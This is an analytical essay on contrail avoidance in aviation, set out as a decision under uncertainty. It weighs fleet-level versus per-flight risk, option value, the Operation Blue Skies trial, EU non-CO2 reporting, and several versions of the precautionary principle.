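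A strict limit on each flight doesn't protect against errors like these either. The risk estimates for all flights come from the same model and forecasting system, so every flight could pass a 5 percent limit and the whole programme could still fail. Certainty about each flight is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for certainty about the fleet. The risk curve of Prather and colleagues is more useful for judging the fleet because it covers the shared uncertainty about how strongly contrails warm the planet. It doesn't show whether the detours avoid contrails, which researchers have to find out from trials.

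Trials can also test a forecast's probabilities only across groups of flights. The forecast in the American trial gave each flight a probability of leaving a visible contrail, but each flight either left one or didn't, so a single result couldn't show whether its probability was right. According to an earlier scientific review reported by GreenAir News, robust statistics on whether diversions avoid contrails were not yet available. The American trial has begun to provide those statistics, but not statistics on warming.

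Individual flights still matter. Borella and colleagues accept that some risk on each flight may be tolerable if the fleet as a whole helps the climate, but they suggest limiting it while contrail avoidance is new. If an early detour visibly produced a long contrail where the usual route would have left none, the loss of public support could stop the programme before it included enough flights for errors to average out. A small first programme also has fewer flights over which errors can average out.

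Regulation may push airlines in the same direction. Since 2025, the European Union has required them to report the estimated non-CO2 effects of their flights. According to Borella and colleagues, the system calculates these effects for each flight within the EU from one weather forecast and one configuration of CoCiP. If regulators later put a price on these effects, an airline could earn credit for preventing 151 tonnes with a detour like flight B's, even though the average across the forecasts was 25. Regulators could reduce this problem by using the average over many forecasts, without requiring near-certainty for each flight.

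The common view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it has less force here than in most cases, because an airline that keeps to the usual route causes the contrail itself. Either route may do harm, and burning slightly less fuel is not a reason to assume the usual one is harmless.

An airline should therefore ask for strong evidence that its programme as a whole reduces warming, but accept considerable uncertainty about each flight. In the first year or two, a limit of 5 percent on each flight could be a reasonable way to earn public trust, since it reduces the benefit by only about an eighth. A limit of zero reduces the benefit by three times as much and still can't guarantee that no detour does harm. Once the programme is large enough for errors to average out, the airline would do better to drop the limit and choose the route with the highest average benefit after counting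 the cost of fuel.

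## Is it better to act now or to wait for evidence?

An airline that is unsure about contrail avoidance can wait for better evidence from trials and satellites. Waiting may save it from a mistake, but its contrails keep warming the planet in the meantime. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends largely on which mistakes people can undo.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a company's activity will do harm of either 0 or 100, with equal probability. If the harm is 100, 10 of it occurs in the first year and 90 later. The company will find out which it is at the end of the first year. At any time it can spend 40 on equipment that prevents all future harm, but it can't resell the equipment.

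The expected harm is 50, so the break-even test favours buying the equipment now. If the company waits a year, though, it has a 50 percent chance of suffering 10 and then paying 40, and a 50 percent chance of losing nothing:

expected loss from waiting = 0.5 × (10 + 40) + 0.5 × 0 = 25

Waiting is better than buying now by 15. Economists call this gain option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in 1974, and Claude Henry did so independently in the same year. In this example, waiting is better whenever

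(chance of no harm) × (cost of the equipment) > (chance of harm) × (harm during the wait)

Here the left side is 20 and the right side is 5. If the equipment cost 4, the left side would be 2 and the company should buy immediately. So an inexpensive mitigation is often not worth delaying, even if the money can't be recovered.

Suppose the mitigation is a service that costs 6 in the first year and 54 afterwards, and the company can cancel it at any time. The harm is again 0 or 100, but if the company does nothing in the first year, the whole harm becomes unavoidable, as when a species dies out. The total cost of 60 is more than the expected harm of 50, so the mitigation fails the break-even test. But the company can pay for a year and cancel if the harm turns out to be 0, for an expected loss of 6 + 0.5 × 54 = 33.

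| Expected loss | Irreversible cost | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the mitigation now | 40 | 60 |
| Never act | 50 | 50 |
| Keep the choice open | 25, by waiting | 33, by acting for a year |

An irreversible cost is a reason to wait, and an irreversible harm is a reason to act early. In 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich applied this kind of reasoning to the precautionary principle.

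The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. In the equipment example, the company's lowest possible expected loss is 40 if it never learns the size of the harm. Learning it after a year reduces the expected loss to 25, so the information is worth 15. Learning it today would reduce the expected loss to 20, so the information would be worth 20. But if the harm were either 50 or 100, the company should buy the equipment at once regardless, and the information would be worth nothing.

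The examples assume that the evidence arrives whatever the company does. Often people can find out whether a mitigation works only by using it, so a company that waits learns nothing. It might do better to run a trial. Suppose it can buy a tenth of the equipment for 4, which prevents a tenth of the first year's harm and shows whether the harm is real. If it is, the company suffers the remaining 9 of that year's harm and pays 36 for the rest of the equipment. The expected loss is 4 + 0.5 × (9 + 36) = 26.5, slightly more than if the company could wait for evidence that arrives anyway.

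### Which part of contrail avoidance is irreversible?

Contrail avoidance differs from most environmental problems because the harm it prevents is shorter-lived than the harm it causes. A contrail disappears within hours, but about a fifth of the CO2 from the extra fuel burned to avoid it stays in the air for thousands of years. An airline that does nothing this winter can still avoid contrails next winter, but it can't take back the CO2 from a detour. Irreversibility, which environmentalists usually cite as a reason to act early, therefore seems to favour waiting here.

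But the amounts also matter. A worldwide programme that made airlines burn 0.3 percent more fuel for a year would add about 2.7 million tonnes of CO2, roughly what the world's airlines emit in a day. If the programme achieved nothing and stopped after that year, the extra CO2 would be its lasting climate damage.

Avoiding contrails has a net benefit even on a measure that counts only the temperature change a century later. *Contrails Avoidance*, a presentation by Shine and Lee (2023) to a Eurocontrol conference, lists several ways to convert the warming effect of 2018's contrails into an equivalent amount of CO2. Global warming potential over 20 years gives 2,400 million tonnes. Counting only the temperature change a century later gives 90 million, or 36 million if contrail forcing warms the surface only 0.4 times as much as the same forcing from CO2. Preventing half of that 36 million would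 still avoid the equivalent of 18 million tonnes, about six times the CO2 from burning 0.3 percent more fuel.

Spending can also be irreversible. In *Uncertainties in mitigating aviation non-CO2 emissions for climate and air quality*, Lee, Allen and colleagues (2023) warn of wasted and expensive efforts "which are not easily reversed". Their warning covers all of aviation's effects other than CO2, but it is most convincing for engines, because a new aircraft takes about 10 years to develop and flies for 20 to 30. Some engine designs reduce nitrogen oxides but burn more fuel, and one study they cite found that a design burning 2 percent more fuel must cut nitrogen oxides by over 43 percent to help the climate. An airline that bought the wrong engines would be stuck with them for decades, but it could stop making detours to avoid contrails the next day, though it wouldn't recover the fuel or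 the money spent on software and training.

### The case for waiting

Shine and Lee made their best-known argument for waiting in a July 2021 commentary for GreenAir, an aviation news site. They accepted that contrails probably warm the planet, but they called early adoption "a gamble where one is never sure of the outcome". Weather models had done poorly at matching the humidity that research aircraft measured, and airlines would have to rely on forecasts, which are even less reliable. They also asked how airlines could earn credit for detours if nobody could tell whether a detour had reduced a flight's total impact. They expected the research to take many years, and suggested that airlines and air traffic managers work on shorter routes and cleaner fuels in the meantime.

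John Green, an aerodynamicist who chaired a group working on contrail avoidance, replied later that year. He argued that Shine and Lee's objections had once been valid but did not account for recent research. In a simulation of Japanese airspace, for example, diverting 1.7 percent of flights reduced the energy trapped by contrails by 59 percent and raised the fleet's fuel use by 0.014 percent. He agreed that poor humidity forecasts were the main obstacle. He wanted an urgent demonstration of contrail avoidance over the North Atlantic, which Shine and Lee had not opposed. They objected to adopting it as a climate policy before researchers had shown that it worked.

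In their 2023 presentation, Shine and Lee supported the objection with data from the Maastricht trial. They looked at 3,398 cases in which controllers left the aircraft on their usual routes.

| | Contrail predicted | No contrail predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Contrail observed | 442 | 248 |
| No contrail observed | 543 | 2,165 |

No contrail appeared in 55 percent of the cases where the forecast had predicted one. Shine and Lee concluded that the method was still exploratory and that nobody could guarantee it would not make things worse.

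The same data also give some support to acting now. Contrails appeared in 45 percent of the cases with a predicted contrail and in only 10 percent of the others. If every aircraft with a predicted contrail had moved to air where the chance was 10 percent, the number of contrails would have fallen from 690 to about 350. About 6 percent of the detours would have replaced a clear route with one that left a contrail. This estimate is optimistic because air just above or below a humid region is probably more humid than average. It also counts contrails rather than their warming. But it shows that a forecast can be useful even when more than half of its alarms are false, provided that false alarms cost little.

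Lee and colleagues, including Shine, had "very low confidence" in contrail avoidance, partly because of the forecasts. They also wrote that scientists had not yet shown that contrail warming was important enough to prevent. One of their reasons was that soot left after a contrail's ice evaporates can help natural ice clouds form. These clouds may have fewer, larger crystals, which fall out sooner, so the clouds trap less heat. Estimates of the effect range from a cooling of 140 milliwatts per square metre, more than twice the usual figure for contrail warming, to a slight warming. If the largest cooling estimate were right, preventing contrails could make the planet warmer.

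That seems unlikely, since a later study they cite found that under 1 percent of the soot particles became active, which would make the effect small. But the satellite study that found net warming over the Americas followed the air for only 12 hours, so it can't rule out a cooling effect after that.

Some of the other criticisms are weaker than they were in 2023. In the American Airlines trial, flights that flew the detours left fewer visible contrails. *Impact of Forecast Stability on Navigational Contrail Avoidance* found in simulations that forecasts made 8 to 24 hours ahead were good enough to plan detours. Critics are still right that nobody can verify how much warming was prevented on a single flight.

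### The case for acting

Smith and colleagues estimated the harm that delaying contrail avoidance would cause. They assumed the world fleet's total distance flown would grow by 3 percent a year until at least 2045, and ran their model 10,000 times with different values for the strength of contrail warming and the climate's response. Without avoidance, contrails warm the planet by an average of 0.054°C by 2050, compared with 0.040°C from aviation's CO2.

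In each avoidance scenario, airlines phase in avoidance across the whole fleet over ten years. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the full programme reduces global contrail forcing.

| Start date | Effectiveness | Warming prevented in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 25% | 0.011°C |
| 2035 | 50% | 0.022°C |
| 2035 | 75% | 0.033°C |
| 2035 | 100% | 0.044°C |
| 2040 | 100% | 0.036°C |
| 2045 | 100% | 0.010°C |

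A perfect programme that starts in 2045 prevents slightly less warming in 2050 than one that starts in 2035 and is only 25 percent effective. Smith and colleagues conclude that a ten-year delay is about as bad as losing 78 percent of a programme's effectiveness.

This result depends heavily on the choice of 2050. A programme that starts in 2045 is only half phased in by then, and temperatures haven't fully responded to that half. The first five years of delay reduce the warming prevented in 2050 by only 0.008°C, while the next five reduce it by 0.026°C. By 2055 the late programme will have run for ten years, as the 2040 programme had by 2050, so it should prevent at least 0.036°C, about three times as much as the 25 percent programme. If the warming prevented is added up over every year, the two programmes are roughly even in 2055, and the late one is ahead after that.

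So a perfect programme started in 2045 would do more good over the century than a poor one started in 2035. But airlines don't have to choose between them, because they can start with poor forecasts and switch to better ones. Smith and colleagues argue that starting early would itself make the programme more effective, since airlines would learn from experience. This is a better argument for starting early than the 78 percent figure, although their simulations don't include such learning.

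They also tested whether the extra fuel could cancel the benefit. In their worst case, avoidance is 25 percent effective, the fleet burns 10 percent more fuel, and air traffic stops growing after 2045. Avoidance still reduced total warming in all 10,000 runs in 2050 and in 91 percent of them in 2100. In 2050, it prevented on average 15 times as much warming as the extra CO2 caused, but in 2100 only 3 times as much. The ratio falls because CO2 builds up from year to year, while contrail warming depends mostly on recent flights. With 0.35 percent more fuel, which is closer to recent estimates, the ratio in 2100 was 86.

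These results assume that contrails and CO2 warm the surface equally for the same forcing. Smith and colleagues say that their conclusions would hold even if contrails warmed it only 0.4 times as much as CO2. That is true for the realistic fuel penalty, where the ratio in 2100 would fall from 86 to about 34. In the worst case, it would fall from 3 to about 1.2, and the chance of a net benefit would be well below 91 percent. But few airlines would continue a programme that raised their fuel use by 10 percent, as the worst case assumes.

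### Which objections does the model answer?

| Objection | Treatment by Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The extra CO2 lasts for centuries | They test up to 10 percent more fuel and follow the warming to 2100 |
| Contrail forcing is poorly known | They use a range of values, all of which warm the planet |
| Contrails may warm the surface less than their forcing suggests | They adjust for this only after the main results |
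| Forecasts may put humid air in the wrong place | They choose the effectiveness in advance |
| Detours may create new contrails | They exclude any overall increase in contrail warming |
| Contrail soot may cool the planet by changing natural clouds | They leave this out |
| Nobody can verify the benefit of a detour | They don't address this |

The model largely resolves the objection about CO2, but not the more serious one about forecasts. Even an effectiveness of 25 percent, which sounds pessimistic, is more than double the 11.6 percent reduction in the American trial across all eligible flights, and that figure covers only visible contrails on selected routes. Trials are needed to find out whether airlines can reach 25 percent.

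On the estimates given earlier, a year of worldwide avoidance would cost airlines $732 million, and the extra CO2 would do about $130 million of damage at $50 a tonne. If avoidance succeeded in removing 70 percent of contrail warming, it would prevent the equivalent of about 200 million tonnes of CO2, worth $10 billion at the same price. By this rough calculation, the year would be worthwhile if the chance of success were above about 9 percent, assuming that failure left contrail warming unchanged. If failure instead raised contrail warming by a tenth, the chance would have to be above about 20 percent.

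The trial results suggest that the chance of a substantial benefit is higher than that. Since airlines could stop after a year, waiting has little option value. The best reason not to start everywhere at once is that most airlines and air traffic controllers don't yet have the software, training or forecasts, so a worldwide programme next year would probably cost more and achieve less than the calculation assumes. A moderate programme that expands as the evidence improves would avoid much of this problem. Jessie Smith, the study's lead author, takes a similar view. In the University of Cambridge's *Changing flight paths could slash aviation's climate impact, study suggests*, she calls large-scale testing "the first step" but says that people should not wait for perfect conditions.

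### Learning from a whole airspace

Operation Blue Skies, which began in August 2026, is a trial of this kind in Shanwick, the eastern half of the North Atlantic air corridor, where Green had hoped to see a demonstration five years earlier. In models, Shanwick accounts for about 5 percent of the world's contrail warming, much of it between November and February. The Aerospace Technology Institute, which helps to manage the trial's public funding, announced that the £5 million programme will last 30 months and run tests on about 20 to 40 days in each of the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28.

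Google and the Met Office, Britain's weather service, will supply forecasts. Controllers at NATS, which manages the airspace, will then ask some aircraft to change altitude by up to 2,000 feet. GreenAir reports that about 10,000 flights a year will cross the airspace during trial hours. The Associated Press's *Google and the UK think changing flights paths could cut down on climate change* (2026, republished by Fortune) says 1 to 5 percent of flights will change course, or 100 to 500 of every 10,000. Paul Hodgson, Google's technical lead for the trial, said this would be enough to show a statistically significant reduction in contrails across the airspace.

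*Operation Blue Skies*, from Contrails.org, explains that most earlier trials dealt with flights one at a time. Moving several aircraft out of the same humid region tests whether controllers can handle the work and whether the region as a whole ends up with fewer contrails. But flights on the same day share forecast errors, so hundreds of diverted flights over 40 to 80 test days provide far fewer than hundreds of independent tests of the forecasts.

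The trial risks very little. In simulations by Borella and colleagues, a detour burned an average of 150 extra kilograms of fuel. At that rate, 500 aircraft making one detour each would burn an extra 75 tonnes, about as much as one and a half flights from New York to London. The trial's budget is less than 1 percent of the estimated annual cost of worldwide avoidance, so the trial could pay for itself by slightly reducing the chance of wasting a year's spending on avoidance.

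Imperial College London and Cambridge will verify the results independently. Marc Stettler and Steven Barrett, the professors who spoke for them at the launch, both helped write the paper by Smith and colleagues. So did Marc Shapiro, the head of Contrails.org, another partner in the trial. Their expertise is useful, but scientists with no previous position on contrail avoidance should also check the data.

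### The European reporting scheme

The European Union has started with a reporting scheme for effects other than CO2, which began in January 2025. Nikov, who presented the scheme for the EU in 2024, stressed that it doesn't put a price on these effects and that one of its aims is to improve scientific knowledge. The scheme expresses each flight's effects as CO2-equivalent over 20, 50 and 100 years, so governments don't have to choose one period yet.

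According to *Non-CO2 MRV* (2026), a position paper from the industry group Airlines for Europe, airlines must report only flights within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and from there to Britain and Switzerland for 2025 and 2026. The scheme therefore excludes the transatlantic flights that most of the trials have studied. The Brussels Times' *New EU aviation tracker tackles contrails and gaps in climate reporting* reported in spring 2026 that the scheme was due to cover all EU-related flights from 2027.

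The software has been late. The Commission and Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, released a first version in September 2025. EBAA's *Joint Letter calling for flexibility policies on non-CO2 emissions* (March 2026) asked for more flexible rules because the tool still wasn't ready. The third version, released that spring, was the first to let airlines, verifiers and national authorities complete the whole process in one system, according to EU Reporter's *Commission and Eurocontrol launch platform to improve monitoring* (2026). The Dutch Emissions Authority told operators that their reporting deadline had moved again, to 30 June 2026.

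Reporting can show which flights probably cause the most warming, but the figures come from a model, so they can't be used to test it. Some figures will also be too high, because an airline that doesn't supply its own data can use default values deliberately set near the maximum. Scientists would learn more from the scheme if they compared the reports with satellite images and trial results.

The Commission must report on the scheme by 31 December 2027 and, if appropriate, propose a law to reduce these effects. Operation Blue Skies will then be early in its second winter, so the Commission may have results from only the first. Airlines for Europe wants any duty to reduce the effects postponed beyond 2027 because it considers the science too immature, according to CAPA's *European airlines raise concerns over delayed NEATS reporting system*.

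A smaller incentive may come sooner. Climate Catalyst's *Made in Europe, flying worldwide* describes a proposal to give airlines free carbon allowances equal to 0.1 percent of their verified emissions if they build contrail avoidance into their flight planning. If avoidance raised an airline's fuel use by 0.1 percent, the allowances would cover the extra CO2, but the airline would still pay for the extra fuel.

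## What does the precautionary principle require when the remedy can also do harm?

European politicians may soon have to decide whether to make airlines avoid contrails before scientists agree on how much good it does. People who favour acting in such cases often appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which governments should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious harm. The principle is easy to apply when the remedy is harmless. But a detour around humid air burns extra fuel and sometimes creates a new contrail, so both supporters and opponents of avoidance can appeal to the principle.

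### The main versions

According to Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the precautionary principle has a precursor in German environmental policy of the mid-1970s, and versions of it have since appeared in at least 14 international documents. The most widely cited version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992).

Thirty-two scientists, lawyers, activists and others proposed a stronger version in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which helped convene the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, adopted a similar rule in *We support the precautionary principle* (2001).

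In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel writes that every application of the principle has three parts: a harm condition (how bad the threat must be), a knowledge condition (how much evidence is enough), and a recommended response.

| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature, 1982 | An activity has "potential adverse effects" | People do not fully understand them | "the activities should not proceed" |
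| Rio Declaration, 1992 | "threats of serious or irreversible damage" | Scientists lack "full scientific certainty" | This is no "reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" |
| Wingspread statement, 1998 | "threats of harm to human health or the environment" | Science has not "fully established" some causes and effects | "precautionary measures should be taken", and the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof |
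| Sierra Club, 2001 | An activity "potentially threatens human health or the environment" | Nobody has proved the activity harmless | The proponent has to prove it |

The Rio version only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. A government that follows it still has to decide whether the damage is serious and whether a measure is cost-effective. The Wingspread version covers any threat of harm and puts the burden of proof on the people behind an activity. The Sierra Club's version repeats Rio's sentence about scientific certainty almost word for word but leaves out "cost-effective".

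Sunstein accepts weak versions like Rio's, which he calls truisms, but useful ones because people sometimes demand certainty. In a survey he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem. Gierens made a similar demand when he wrote that people should not take mitigation measures with uncertain outcomes. Accepting the Rio version means rejecting that demand, but it doesn't show that contrail avoidance is worth its cost.

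Responses can also be milder than a ban. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. The European reporting scheme for contrails is a form of disclosure.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein criticizes the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he takes to mean that governments must regulate any plausible danger to people or the environment, however thin the evidence and however high the cost. He objects that it gives no guidance, because regulation and inaction both create risks. A government that followed it consistently would have to reject every option, including doing nothing. The more common criticism is that following it would be ruinously expensive.

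One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. A stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved from 5 to 112 lives. But if the cost forced local water companies to close, people might dig private wells whose water contained even more arsenic. Similarly, a ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal, and long safety tests for a new drug protect patients from side effects but deny others a treatment they need.

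Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one risk and ignore the others. For example, they notice losses more than missed gains, and they tend to believe nature is benign. With contrails, these habits could make people worry about the detour because it departs from normal practice, or about the contrail because it is human interference with the sky.

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs replies that the strong version doesn't require governments to eliminate all risk or ignore trade-offs. It mainly shifts the burden of proof, so that companies have to research the dangers of their products before anyone is harmed. The Wingspread statement partly supports this reading, since it also requires decision-makers to examine every alternative, "including no action".

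Shifting the burden of proof could help with contrails. If airlines had to show that their contrails did little harm, they would have a reason to fit more aircraft with accurate humidity sensors. But a burden of proof can settle a decision only if people agree on whose activity is in question. Airlines would have to prove that contrails are harmless if the activity is flying, while supporters of contrail avoidance would have to prove that detours are harmless if it is rerouting, and at present neither side could do so.

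### Contrails on both sides of the argument

Transport & Environment, a European campaign group, invokes the precautionary principle to support acting now. In its paper *Managing complexity*, Kunkel, López de la Osa García and Vitry (2026) argue that inaction could do a lot of harm, while acting too early would do little. They expect that if the contrail models turned out to be systematically wrong, the worst result would be a small increase in CO2 from unnecessary detours.

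A sceptic who shares Shine and Lee's fear that rerouting might backfire could use the same principle to argue against it. Under the World Charter's wording, an airline that doesn't fully understand the effects of its detours shouldn't make them. Sunstein's objection applies here, because the airline doesn't fully understand the effects of its usual routes either, and cancelling its flights to avoid both risks might harm patients who depend on medicines that travel by air.

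Transport & Environment doesn't need the strong version of the principle, because its argument compares two possible mistakes, much like minimax regret. The comparison omits the risk that a badly planned detour can create a contrail as well as waste fuel, but including that risk doesn't change the result for a worldwide programme. On the estimates given earlier, a successful year would prevent warming equivalent to about 200 million tonnes of CO2. A year in which the detours raised contrail warming by a tenth would add about 30 million tonnes, including the CO2 from the extra fuel. The group is therefore right that the two mistakes differ greatly in size, although its argument rests on estimated harms and benefits rather than on precaution.

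### Gardiner's conditions

Some philosophers have tried to make the principle more precise by identifying it with maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates a problem this can cause with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment will work and whether the lake needs it.

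| Loss | The treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| Do nothing | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst loss is 12, compared with 17 for the treatment. Minimax regret favours the treatment, because its maximum regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson defends maximin as the precautionary choice, while Chisholm and Clarke defend minimax regret. Steel points out that a principle meant to guide policy can't be identical to two rules that contradict each other.

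Contrail avoidance has the same structure. In the worst case, contrails warm the planet strongly and the detours fail, so the world gets all the contrail warming plus the CO2 from the extra fuel. Under maximin, airlines should therefore keep to their usual routes, however little extra fuel the detours burn. By the same reasoning, nobody should buy a smoke alarm, because the house might burn down anyway and the owner would also have lost the price of the alarm.

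The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids such results by restricting maximin to special cases. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he borrowed conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for principles of justice that people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Contrail avoidance meets only some of these conditions.

| Condition for using maximin | Does contrail avoidance meet it? |
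|---|---|
| Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities | Partly. Scientists have rough ranges for the warming, and trials show how often detours work |
| People care little about any gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees | Probably. Fuel use rises by a few tenths of a percent or less |
| The cautious option guarantees an acceptable result, and the alternatives could be unacceptable | No. Detours can fail, and contrails alone are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |
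| The feared outcomes are realistic | Yes |

Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't apply, and neither side can use it to settle the question. This is true even though contrails contribute to climate change, which Gardiner considers a central case for precaution. Kunkel and colleagues cite estimates that contrails account for 1 to 2 percent of global warming, and removing such a small share couldn't guarantee that the world avoids a climate catastrophe.

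Even for climate change as a whole, the conditions may be too simple. In *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) argue that Rawls could give his two options exact definitions because he was describing a thought experiment. But governments must choose between policies whose effects they can't fully predict, and some of those policies carry serious risks. For example, a strict climate policy might help elect a government that abandons climate policy.

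Steel objects instead that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that rules which usually conflict with maximin would lead to the same choice. The conditions therefore give little guidance when a precaution is expensive or might fail. This criticism is fair in the case of contrails, where people disagree mainly about whether the remedy works.

### Steel's consistency test

Steel answers Sunstein with proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the severity and plausibility of the threat. He divides this into two requirements. Consistency means the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that meet the first requirement.

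Some defenders of the principle had tried the simpler solution of ignoring any threat without a minimum level of evidence. Steel replies that the contradiction returns once there is enough evidence that the precaution does harm too. He also rejects judging a precaution only by the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, doctors who give surgery patients antibiotics to prevent infections should also consider the risk of breeding resistant bacteria.

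Whether contrail avoidance passes the consistency test depends on which version of the precautionary principle is used. A rule against any activity that might add to global warming fails the test, because it would prohibit both contrails and burning the extra fuel needed to avoid them.

A rule against irreversible harm would count against flying at all, whichever route the plane takes. A sceptic might prefer such a rule because the CO2 from a detour lasts far longer than a contrail, but the usual route burns over 99 percent as much fuel as a typical detour, so it emits nearly as much CO2.

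A third rule could include a threshold:

if there is good evidence that an activity causes warming equivalent to at least 10 million tonnes of CO2 a year, reduce it

Contrails are well above the threshold, at about 290 million tonnes on the central estimate used earlier and about 18 million on the lowest. The extra fuel for a worldwide programme would add about 2.7 million tonnes, which is below the threshold. The detours would exceed it only if they raised total contrail warming by about 2.5 percent or more. Nobody can rule that out, but there is no good evidence for it, and aircraft left fewer visible contrails in both the American and Maastricht trials. A worldwide programme therefore passes the consistency test.

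The threshold of 10 million tonnes is arbitrary. A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a related objection, that his reliance on vague terms such as "catastrophic" and "irreversible" leaves no clear basis for judging which harms count. But here any threshold from 3 million to 18 million tonnes would give the same answer, even on the lowest estimate of contrail warming. The standard of evidence matters more, because if the rule required only a possibility of harm instead of good evidence, it would recommend against the programme as well as against contrails.

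The test is less helpful for some individual flights. On the London to Newark flight described earlier, either route could have left a very harmful contrail, depending on where the humid air turned out to be. A rule strict enough to exclude the usual route would probably exclude the detour too, so the airline would still have to compare the two routes' average results across many forecasts.

One reason to begin with flights on autumn and winter nights is that fewer detours would be needed to prevent the same amount of warming. Kunkel and colleagues calculate that these flights cause 25 percent of Europe's contrail warming but make up only 10 percent of its traffic. Model results are also more consistent for night-time contrails, so there is less risk of preventing one that would have cooled the planet.

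At 35,000 feet, climbing 2,000 feet takes an aircraft out of the contrail-forming region in about 35 percent of cases, while climbing 4,000 feet does so in about 60 percent. The smaller climb may cost less but is more likely to fail. Steel's requirement to prefer the cheaper precaution therefore makes sense only if people first decide how much of the harm they want to remove, because otherwise the cheapest consistent precaution might be to reroute a single flight.

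### Harms with no credible upper limit

A threshold or a break-even comparison is harder to use when nobody can say how bad the harm might be. The economist Martin Weitzman's 2009 "dismal theorem" shows that, under certain assumptions, the expected harm from a catastrophe can be infinite. A cost-benefit analysis would then justify almost any sacrifice to prevent the catastrophe.

Weitzman asked how much people today should give up to guarantee people in the future one extra unit of consumption. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less. On one common assumption,

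value of an extra unit = 1 / c²

where c is future consumption as a fraction of today's. If a disaster halves consumption, an extra unit becomes four times as valuable. To find the expected value, an economist multiplies the value in each possible future by its probability and adds up the results.

Suppose there is a 1 in 3 chance that consumption falls to a half, a 1 in 9 chance that it falls to a quarter, a 1 in 27 chance that it falls to an eighth, and so on for ever. These possibilities contribute

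4/3 + 16/9 + 64/27 + …

Each number is larger than the one before, so the total has no limit. If the chances were 1 in 5, 1 in 25, 1 in 125 and so on, the numbers would shrink, and the expected value, including the chance of no disaster, would be 4.75.

The first set of chances has a fatter tail, meaning that probability falls more slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid in climate economics, because scientists have to estimate the range of possible warming from limited data. He thought the theorem showed that the results of a cost-benefit analysis can depend heavily on what economists assume about the worst cases, but he didn't conclude that the world should spend everything it has on preventing climate change.

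William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expected value is finite and economists can compare costs and benefits as usual.

If we assume in the first example that consumption never falls below about a thousandth of today's level, the expected value is about 68. If we lower the limit to a millionth, it is about 1,258, and a quarter of that comes from a single outcome with a probability of about 1 in 3.5 billion. Nordhaus is right that a limit makes the expected value finite, but Weitzman's practical point still stands because the result depends on where people set the limit, and they have almost no evidence to guide that choice.

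### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The same problem can arise with finite harms. Someone might claim that an activity has a one in a billion chance of doing a trillion dollars of damage, for an expected harm of $1,000. If others think the probability is a thousand times smaller, the claimant can bring the expected harm back to $1,000 by saying the damage would be a thousand times larger. An opponent could make equally speculative claims about the remedy, and Sunstein's objection would apply again.

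Sunstein thinks a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, but that a huge investment against a one-in-a-billion risk makes sense only if the harm would be truly catastrophic. The hard part is deciding where to draw the line between such cases. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that two natural ways of drawing it conflict with conditions that many people would expect a reasonable decision rule to meet.

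The first is to ignore very small differences in catastrophic risk. But suppose there are a thousand policies in a row, each slightly more profitable than the one before and very slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Each step looks like an improvement, because the extra risk is small enough to ignore. Yet the last policy is much riskier than the first, so the first is preferable under the precautionary principle, which makes the preferences circular.

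The second is to ignore any catastrophic risk below a fixed level. This avoids the circle, but then regulators can't safely judge policies one at a time. A thousand products could each fall below the level even though their combined risk was far above it. To prevent this, regulators would have to assess together every product they will ever consider, which Stefánsson says is not feasible.

His proofs assume that people can at least say which outcomes are more likely than others, but *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends related results to cases of deep uncertainty. Steel responds that defenders of the principle should give up some of the conditions. They can do so, but they would have to accept some of the odd choices that those conditions are meant to prevent.

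People can demand evidence that a threat is plausible before giving it any weight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a proposal by the philosopher David Resnik, who would ask whether a feared harm fits with accepted science, resembles past cases or explains known facts. This would exclude many invented disasters, but it wouldn't settle how much to give up to prevent the plausible ones.

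### The upper limit on contrail warming

The harm from contrails has a plausible upper limit, unlike that from some of the disasters people fear from AI, because each contrail lasts only hours and their total effect depends on the number of flights. Johansson and colleagues' highest estimate is that a year's contrails do about twice as much damage as the CO2 from the same flights. That would be equivalent to about 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2, or roughly $90 billion of damage at $50 a tonne. The true figure might be somewhat higher, but the harm would still be limited.

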